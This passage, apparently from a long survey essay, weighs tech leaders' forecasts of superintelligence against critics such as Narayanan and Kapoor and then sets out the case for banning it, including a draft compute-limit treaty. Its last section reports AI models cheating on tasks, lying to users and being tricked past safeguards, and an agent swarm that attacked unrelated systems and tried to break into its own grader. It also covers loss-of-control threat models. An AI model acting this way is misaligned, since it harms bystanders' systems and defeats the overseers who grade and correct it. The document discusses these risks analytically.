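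To find the middle ground he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output that one more worker brings when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? The answer depends on what else the task requires. He lists five factors that would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful:

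- The speed of the physical world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Inherent complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies orbiting one another. Even very powerful AI could predict their behaviour only slightly further ahead than people with computers can now.
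- Human constraints. Laws, habits and government decisions slow change, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical law. A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

A made-up project shows how much such limits matter. Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a new material, eight for thinking and two for waiting for test results. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes a little over two years, which is less than five times faster overall. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a month.

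Amodei replies that the two years of waiting are not fixed either. Given time, AI could find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, design instruments to collect the missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. If the AI in the made-up project found a test that took one year instead of two, the gain would roughly double. So he expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, although physical laws will always remain a constraint.

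Amodei's claim is more modest than premise 3. He holds that more intelligence would help a great deal in many fields, and that enough of it could loosen most of the other limits, but he does not claim that intelligence is the scarcest resource in every field today.

### Why ten times faster and not a hundred

Amodei develops the idea most fully for biology, where he once did research. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He argues that they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

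He gives several reasons. These discoveries often come from the same few people, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

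On this basis, Amodei makes his best-known estimate, that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 years in one, the longer period allows for a delay at the start. Some experiments have to happen in sequence, and new equipment takes time to design and build, so even very clever researchers could not get the main results within the first year. After that, many projects could finish in parallel.

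The independence of the discoveries is probably the most important of these reasons, since without it a million copies would spend much of their time waiting for one another. The late arrival of gene editing is weaker evidence, because hindsight makes the path to it look shorter than it was. Repeated success may also be partly due to the funding and laboratories that a first success brings. One of Amodei's own examples even counts against his argument. He says that a lack of support from other scientists held up mRNA vaccines for years, but that means somebody already had the idea and the delay belongs under human constraints.

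Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. It also comes from a single field, and the argument gives no reason to expect the same speedup in building houses or passing laws.

Amodei gave human constraints more attention in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, he wrote, and without reform a surge of candidates designed with AI would "simply jam or overload this system". Seven or eight years is most of the period in which he expects up to a century of progress. He believes that drugs that work very well need smaller trials and can win approval faster, but he now wants governments to prepare for them. In the same essay he extends his reasoning to economic growth and military power.

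### Energy, and robots that build robots

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, starts from two scarce resources rather than Amodei's one. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen", have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance as well, people could in theory have anything else.

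His reasoning depends on processes that reinforce themselves. AI tools already help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Progress would speed up if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year or a month. Useful products also bring in money for more data centres. Once people have made the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

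The robots are Altman's answer to the slowness of the physical world, but how much they would help depends on how fast they could multiply. A million robots would become about a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, and four million if it doubled every five years. Altman gives no doubling time, so he shows that such growth is possible but not that it would be fast. More robots also wouldn't make cells divide or a planning authority decide any sooner.

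Altman expects automated construction of data centres to bring the cost of intelligence down to nearly the cost of electricity. He wrote that an average ChatGPT query in 2025 used about 0.34 watt-hours, which costs roughly three thousandths of a cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI agent that works on a problem for days uses far more electricity.

Altman also wrote in the essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that can reach novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first prediction, but his case for material abundance depends much more on the robots.

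He calls the change "gentle" because he expects people to get used to each advance almost as soon as it arrives. He concedes that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but says the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before. He adds that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

### An agent for every person

Zuckerberg more or less takes it for granted that superintelligence will exist. In a July 2026 newspaper article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the question of the age is who will have access to it. He argues for giving it to everyone partly for reasons of fairness and power, and partly because he believes that the great advances came from outside established institutions. His examples, according to PPC Land,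 are the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop, the bookbinder's apprentice Michael Faraday, and a boy in a garage who thought that everyone could have a computer.

If that theory is right, the way to speed up progress is to equip as many people as possible with advanced AI. "Everyone will soon have invention superpowers," Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay on which Chan and Ortutay reported. He complained that most other AI companies build for companies, governments and other institutions, and predicted that power will shift from individuals to those institutions if such AI companies lead. He rejected the reply that advanced AI is too dangerous to spread so widely. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes his view that an "extreme concentration of power" can't be the only safe path.

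He also wants superintelligence to be used mainly to invent new things, and less to automate existing work. According to PPC Land's account of the essay, he thinks society has to choose because computing power is limited, and whatever companies use to replace office work is not available for invention.

This theory is hard to reconcile with Amodei's. If a tiny number of exceptional researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, giving an agent to billions of people might add less than giving machines access to more laboratories. Faraday is also a doubtful example because, although he had little schooling, he made his discoveries about electricity at the Royal Institution in London, which employed him and gave him a laboratory.

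Zuckerberg's claim is more plausible for software, where an inventor needs little beyond a computer. Hassabis gave an example in a December 2026 talk, according to *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He said that at the start of his career, about 15 people took a year and a half to make the video game *Theme Park*, and that one person with ideas and taste can now do what used to take a whole team.

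Premise 3 hardly applies to the personal agent's uses at home. Zuckerberg tells a story of an agent that helps him and his daughter bake, but a lack of intelligence isn't what slows down baking with a child. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the story. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, quotes her asking what the AI does "that a loving father couldn't do".

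### Separate systems for separate fields

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agrees that intelligence drives progress. He credits human intelligence and technology with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 over the past 250 years, and he thinks further gains would be much harder without AI. But he doubts that anyone should build a system that exceeds people at everything. Such a system would keep improving, so every company, start-up and government that had one would have to keep it under control "constantly, in perpetuity". He says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He therefore prefers specialised systems, which he hopes would still bring almost all of the benefits.

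Whether they could depends on how many of AI's benefits specialised systems can provide without general ones. AlphaFold is the best evidence that specialised systems can provide them. The single laboratory that Hassabis had hoped for would also have produced such systems. He compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, in a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June. AGI might have arrived ten years later, he said, but in the meantime researchers could have split off specialised systems for problems such as curing diseases.

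Amodei's argument for biology requires AI with broader abilities than that. He insists that he means a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would choose experiments, invent methods and connect findings from distant parts of the field.

Suleyman's examples are also broader than his principle. He names three uses for humanist superintelligence, and only medicine is a single field. An AI companion that helps people to learn, work and cope with daily life has to know something about nearly everything. He predicts plentiful clean energy before 2040, and says it would require advances in materials, batteries, electricity grids, supply chains, carbon removal and nuclear fusion. He also repeats the hope of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI might raise world economic growth to 10 percent, which is a large effect to expect from a set of specialised tools. He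 concedes that less cautious developers may move faster.

### Solving intelligence first

Hassabis gave his most recent account on 3 December 2026, in a public conversation with Sally Kornbluth, the president of MIT. He had just stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He is now its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet and chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, according to Zewe's *What does it mean to be a scientist* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that he said humanity had reached the foothills of the singularity, his phrase for the beginning of a new era, and might be a few years from AGI. In October he had estimated that AGI was two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

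He expects these effects from AGI itself, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The plan he showed investors in 2010, which contains premises 1 and 3, had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. By "everything else" he mainly meant the big questions of science and medicine. 澎湃新闻 reports that he still puts faster discovery ahead of automating everyday tasks and would like to use AGI to work on the fundamental laws of physics.

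In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI might have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He had earlier multiplied the two figures at Stanford and spoken of a hundredfold change, telling the audience that the numbers were probably an underestimate. Amodei's main estimate for biology is a tenfold increase in speed, so Hassabis is claiming considerably more, and for the whole of society. He gives no calculation for his numbers, which are best read as an attempt to convey scale.

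Like Altman, he expects abundance. In his July essay he raises the possibility that resources will no longer limit human progress, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he foresees "radical abundance" after a turbulent transition of about a decade. He told his Stanford audience that economists' scepticism astounded him, because he thought they should already be designing the new kind of economic system that a world without scarcity would need. He is more worried than Altman about the pace. At MIT he said that the race between companies and countries left too little room for careful science, and in July he proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

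Hassabis is also more exact than the other leaders about what AI still lacks. At MIT, according to 虎嗅网, he named jagged, or uneven, capability and a lack of real originality. He said that thinking of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is often harder than proving it. By his account, premise 1 does not yet hold. He expects fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to advance first. The physical sciences will still have to wait for experiments, and in medicine, drug data are scarce and trials are slow. Amodei's list of limits also includes these three.

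AlphaFold, Hassabis's best example, can support both sides of the argument about premise 3. By his account at Stanford, biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in some 50 years of laboratory work, and most people expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. DeepMind managed with the existing data, and then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. So cleverness made up for missing data, but only after half a century of experiments had produced the initial data. About four million researchers now use the results. Hassabis doesn't think one such success is enough to persuade the public. "There should be 20 AlphaFolds," he said at Stanford, and he urged his field to cure cancer instead of talking hypothetically about it.

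## The case that institutions set the pace, and that the goal is ill-defined

Even 20 AlphaFolds would improve medicine only as fast as drug companies, regulators and hospitals could put them to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays of this kind apply to AI in general. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but at a speed set by people and organisations. Other critics object to the goal itself. They think "superintelligence" and "AGI" are too vague to guide research, and that the vagueness benefits the companies that use the terms.

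### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and think it will probably spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades.

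They divide the process into steps, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrated the steps with software:

| Step | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method or capability | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Application | Companies turn it into products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
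| Adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and habits persist |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | "Extreme personalization", presumably software made to fit each user | Many parties have to agree |

Adaptation usually takes longest, and the history of electricity shows why. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked.

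AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which counts slightly against their argument because a product change removed a barrier that looked like human habit.

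Some barriers are harder to remove through product design. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of the delay are plain. They also describe two less familiar obstacles. AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts stay slow. And in competitive fields such as law, rivals may use the time they save to compete harder. If lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many filings, the court won't reach a verdict any sooner.

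### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence by itself confers power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People became powerful mainly by making tools and learning to use them, without much change in their brains. On this view, an AI system's power depends heavily on what people connect it to, such as bank accounts, laboratories or other computers. That is one reason they think people can control AI without first solving alignment. But companies have strong commercial reasons to make those connections, because customers have little use for an agent that can't open their files.

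They also call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that because people can use AI as a tool, AI alone should be compared with people equipped with AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

The word "incoherent" overstates the objection. The comparison would stop favouring people if adding them no longer improved the machine's results. Genewein and colleagues considered this demanding standard and set it aside. Chess has more or less reached that point, since a grandmaster can add very little to the strongest programs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think few real tasks resemble it, a prediction that evidence can test.

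They offered two such tests, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple software, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that forecasting doesn't reward huge amounts of calculation the way chess does, and that good teams already come close to the accuracy the available data allows.

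Recent results cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In December, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* described a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. A tie is still consistent with the prediction, but the professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025, about when Narayanan and Kapoor made it.

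### Would AI have to wait for people?

The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, AI can also do much of the work in the adaptation step. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have no employees to retrain and no old routines to unlearn, and it could take customers from companies that changed slowly.

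This answers the points about learning and habit well, but it is weaker on law and collective decisions, because a company without employees would still need a licence to run a hospital or permission to build a power line. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, also deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Slow adaptation also gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their case about jobs but not about safety. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and how well society can prepare. Someone could therefore expect the economy to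 change gradually over decades and still expect serious harm within a few years.

It is also hard to know what would count against the theory. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told new sympathisers not to judge the theory by a weak product, or by a breakthrough if one came the next day. This advice fits the theory, which predicts slow effects rather than slow research, but it leaves them with a claim that they themselves call almost tautological. They do say that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

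### What changed in November 2026

Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed considerably. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. They said they had barely discussed it because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory as holding "unless and until" some break with the past occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He noted that AI had begun to change the audience's jobs before most other people's, but still expected no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

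In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In it, they moved further towards the companies' predictions about capability. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their research agenda.

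They still hold their main claim, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to check and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the leading AI agents produced.

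The quadrant in the title comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in the corner they call technological determinism, where people expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics are there too, since they also assume that only capability matters. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and complain that few others do.

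Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but they think the useful question is whether testing can become faster, perhaps through computer simulation or different regulation.

Amodei reached much the same conclusion in June 2026, when he asked governments to prepare for many more new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues cite his *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of determinism, which is somewhat unfair because the essay lists five limits on what intelligence can do. They still disagree, mostly about speed. Amodei thinks AI can loosen many of the limits within five to ten years of its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate was decades, and they think that AI cannot loosen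 many of the limits, and should not be able to.

### Too vague to guide research

A goal should help people choose between projects. Suppose an AI company can make its model either better at mathematics or more reliable with hospital records. "Superintelligence" covers both, so it gives no reason to prefer one, and the company will probably choose whichever is easier to measure or sell.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this case about AGI. The traps it describes include an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about aims, and "generality debt", in which researchers put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will do everything. It recommends pursuing several specific goals at once and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

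DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, with its 20,000 experts and ten-year problem, gives the word a fairly definite meaning, which answers part of the complaint. It doesn't help anyone choose between the mathematics and the hospital records. Still, vague aims have not always stopped researchers from making progress. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 grant proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she says it was already a marketing term then, one that grouped unrelated problems, appealed to a funder and set the proposal's authors apart from a rival field called cybernetics. But the proposal's topics included artificial neural networks, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

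Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, show how a vague definition can serve whoever writes it. They call companies' definitions "very clearly political instruments", because each draws attention to what its author sells and affects what investors and regulators will ask to see. They also discuss two cases in which the definition had legal consequences. Under the reported $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, they argue, the companies might gain from delay or from keeping their models' abilities unclear. Elon Musk, by contrast, had an interest in saying that AGI had arrived, and he claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of it.

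Other critics object to where the goal came from. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), connect the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, which seeks to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. An idea with bad origins can still be correct, so this history settles little about whether superintelligence is possible. Their engineering argument is stronger. They say that nobody can test whether a system is safe for its purpose if its makers have not said what the purpose is. Ordinary computers have no single purpose either, but users can test them for particular jobs before relying on them, and could do the same with AI. Somebody would have to test each use, which is slower than testing once.

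Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks the brain has limits but can still learn an enormous range of things. In 2026, LeCun and several colleagues proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal, meaning specialised systems judged by how quickly they learn new tasks. LeCun's argument is a problem for anyone who treats the human mind as the measure of generality. It is less of a problem for the companies' forecasts, because a system that could quickly learn to beat people at any important task would satisfy many of them.

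In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues objected to the very aim of outperforming people. They thought this aim treated intelligence as something a machine has on its own, when people mostly think together, and they feared it would concentrate power in an engineering elite. They preferred AI that adds to what people can do together.

The critics' own label, "AI as Normal Technology", has some of the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but they doubted it would convey their opposition to the superintelligence view. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, asks what is normal about the future Narayanan seemed to describe in an interview, in which chief executives can leave most of their big decisions to AI. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, admired the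 phrase partly because it would fit on a bumper sticker.

### How promises attract money and staff

Sociologists of technology study how promises influence people before anyone knows whether the promises are true. Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers announce that something is possible, funders and rivals begin to plan for it, and soon it is too risky for anyone to ignore. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a shared timetable and spent what they needed to keep to it, so the forecast came true partly because they believed it.

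Superintelligence has similarly attracted resources, as Meta's hiring from its rivals and investors' valuation of Safe Superintelligence show. Political leaders use the term too. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins". Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and distorts policy, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of rogue machines.

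But a promise can fulfil itself only if money can buy the progress it predicts. Moore's law held for decades because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller, and it slowed when that became very hard. If more computing power and more researchers produce better AI, the promise of superintelligence will help to fulfil itself. Otherwise, investors will have paid for many data centres without getting the AI they were promised.

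Another sociologist, Donald MacKenzie, noticed while studying missile guidance that the people who build a technology often know its uncertainties well, while committed supporters further from the work are more confident. He called this pattern the certainty trough. It suggests that a politician's or investor's confidence in superintelligence deserves less weight than a researcher's. The pattern fits the heads of AI companies less well, because they are close to the research and also have to sell it.

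### The argument from self-interest

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* bluntly accuses the people who build these systems of self-interest, calling them the "loudest prophets of superintelligence". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) extends the suspicion to AI researchers and attributes unfounded claims to causes ranging from badly designed tests to deception.

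A chief executive's motive to raise money can make an announcement that superintelligence is near almost useless as evidence, but it gives an observer no reason to think superintelligence less likely to be near than before. Suppose the observer starts by putting the chance at 50 percent. If the executive would make the announcement 90 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, the observer should raise the estimate to about 82 percent. If an executive who is raising money would make it 80 percent of the time even when it was false, the estimate should rise only to about 53 percent.

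For the same reason, statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more attention, such as Amodei's doubt that a century of biology could fit into one year and Hassabis's list of what AI still lacks. Critics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book about their theory and, with Bommasani, have founded an organisation based on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but neither that nor their interests would make them wrong.

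The companies also didn't invent the belief to raise money. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Hassabis already held his view of AI when he was struggling to get a minute with an investor. Even Farrell and Shalizi, who think it "a scandal" that the idea still shapes debate, trace it to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s. Believing in the idea so early is good evidence that people were sincere, but little evidence that they were right, because there wasn't much to go on in 1965 or 1993. The sociologists could still be right even if the believers are sincere, since investors can pick out sincere believers and make them powerful.

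Dismissing everything as marketing is also risky. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that much of the political left has done so and has largely left the debate about a major threat and opportunity to the right.

The forecasting record is better evidence than anyone's motives. Altman was right about novel insights in 2026, but one correct prediction proves little when executives make so many. Even the critics Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was eerily accurate about the course of AI technology up to 2026.

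Kokotajlo's predictions about society, by contrast, mostly did not get even the direction right, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and he conceded as much. Other people did little better. Many had expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened on a large scale when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025, and hardly anyone had foreseen how many users would turn to chatbots for companionship.

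## The case against building superintelligence, and the companies' replies

People who expect AI to improve quickly do not all want companies to build superintelligence. Some of the most determined opponents largely agree with the companies about what is technically possible. They reject the goal because they think that whoever reached it would probably lose control of the result. Their argument has three steps:

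1. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than people will do what people want.
2. If such a system turned against people, or simply ignored their interests, they might never get a second chance.
3. Competition pushes companies and countries to go ahead before anyone has solved the problem.

They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until the first step is no longer true.

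### Why a failure might be permanent

The best-known version of this argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until a model scores well in training. Because they don't write the model's goals in code, the goals that result may not be the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because it was rich in energy, but whose descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

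Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the same institute, add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that companies have failed at much easier problems. Users could still trick models into producing material that developers had tried to block, and some models cheated on tasks or lied to their users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a more serious incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

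Such failures show that current training is unreliable, but they don't rule out improvement. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, methods that succeed on weaker models would still be untested on the systems where failure matters most.

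Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people could lose control even of a system with good intentions. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a superintelligence might work hundreds of times faster than people, who could neither understand nor predict it. OpenAI's leaders conceded much of this in November 2026, when they wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

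### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

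*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, repeats the demand almost word for word. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement by a group of online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers, is milder and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

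These lists of names show that opposition crosses political lines, but not that it is right. The Statement's two conditions are also vague, because it sets no share of scientists that would count as a consensus and no test of public support. A ban would also have to distinguish superintelligence from permitted AI, which is hard when the word "superintelligence" has so many definitions.

Aguirre separates acceptable from unacceptable AI using three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow AI that is very capable but narrow, or general but under constant human supervision. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. Legal limits and security features in AI chips would cap the computing power available for training and running models. Developers of systems with all three properties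 would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. These rules would be difficult to apply because companies already sell general-purpose agents that work for long stretches on their own, and regulators would have to decide when an existing kind of product had become too capable.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote the text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. Its main limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

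- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the treaty's upper limit of computing power to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so the treaty would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

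Compliance checks would depend mostly on tracking chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which frontier companies need by the thousand. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and then track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.

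The research ban would be much harder to enforce, since an algorithm can be written down in a notebook. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, among other methods. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions, and other countries could disrupt its project if necessary.

In November 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will for it. They also admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead, and that it would risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. By their own reasoning, the computing limits become less safe each year as algorithms improve.

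### "Others would build it anyway"

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gives, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has also suggested he joined the race because it would happen without him.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants one company or country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The reply is much weaker against a treaty that binds everyone. If each company builds a dangerous system because the others will, they may all end up with a result none wanted.

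It is uncertain whether China would agree. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States against provoking it. Alibaba's chief executive names superintelligence as the final goal, but one company's ambition is weak evidence of a government's plans. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he says the United States should resume research, as slowly as it safely can, only if China seems determined to race regardless.

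Amodei also argues that a careful company improves the others by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic still has to race to superintelligence to lead by example.

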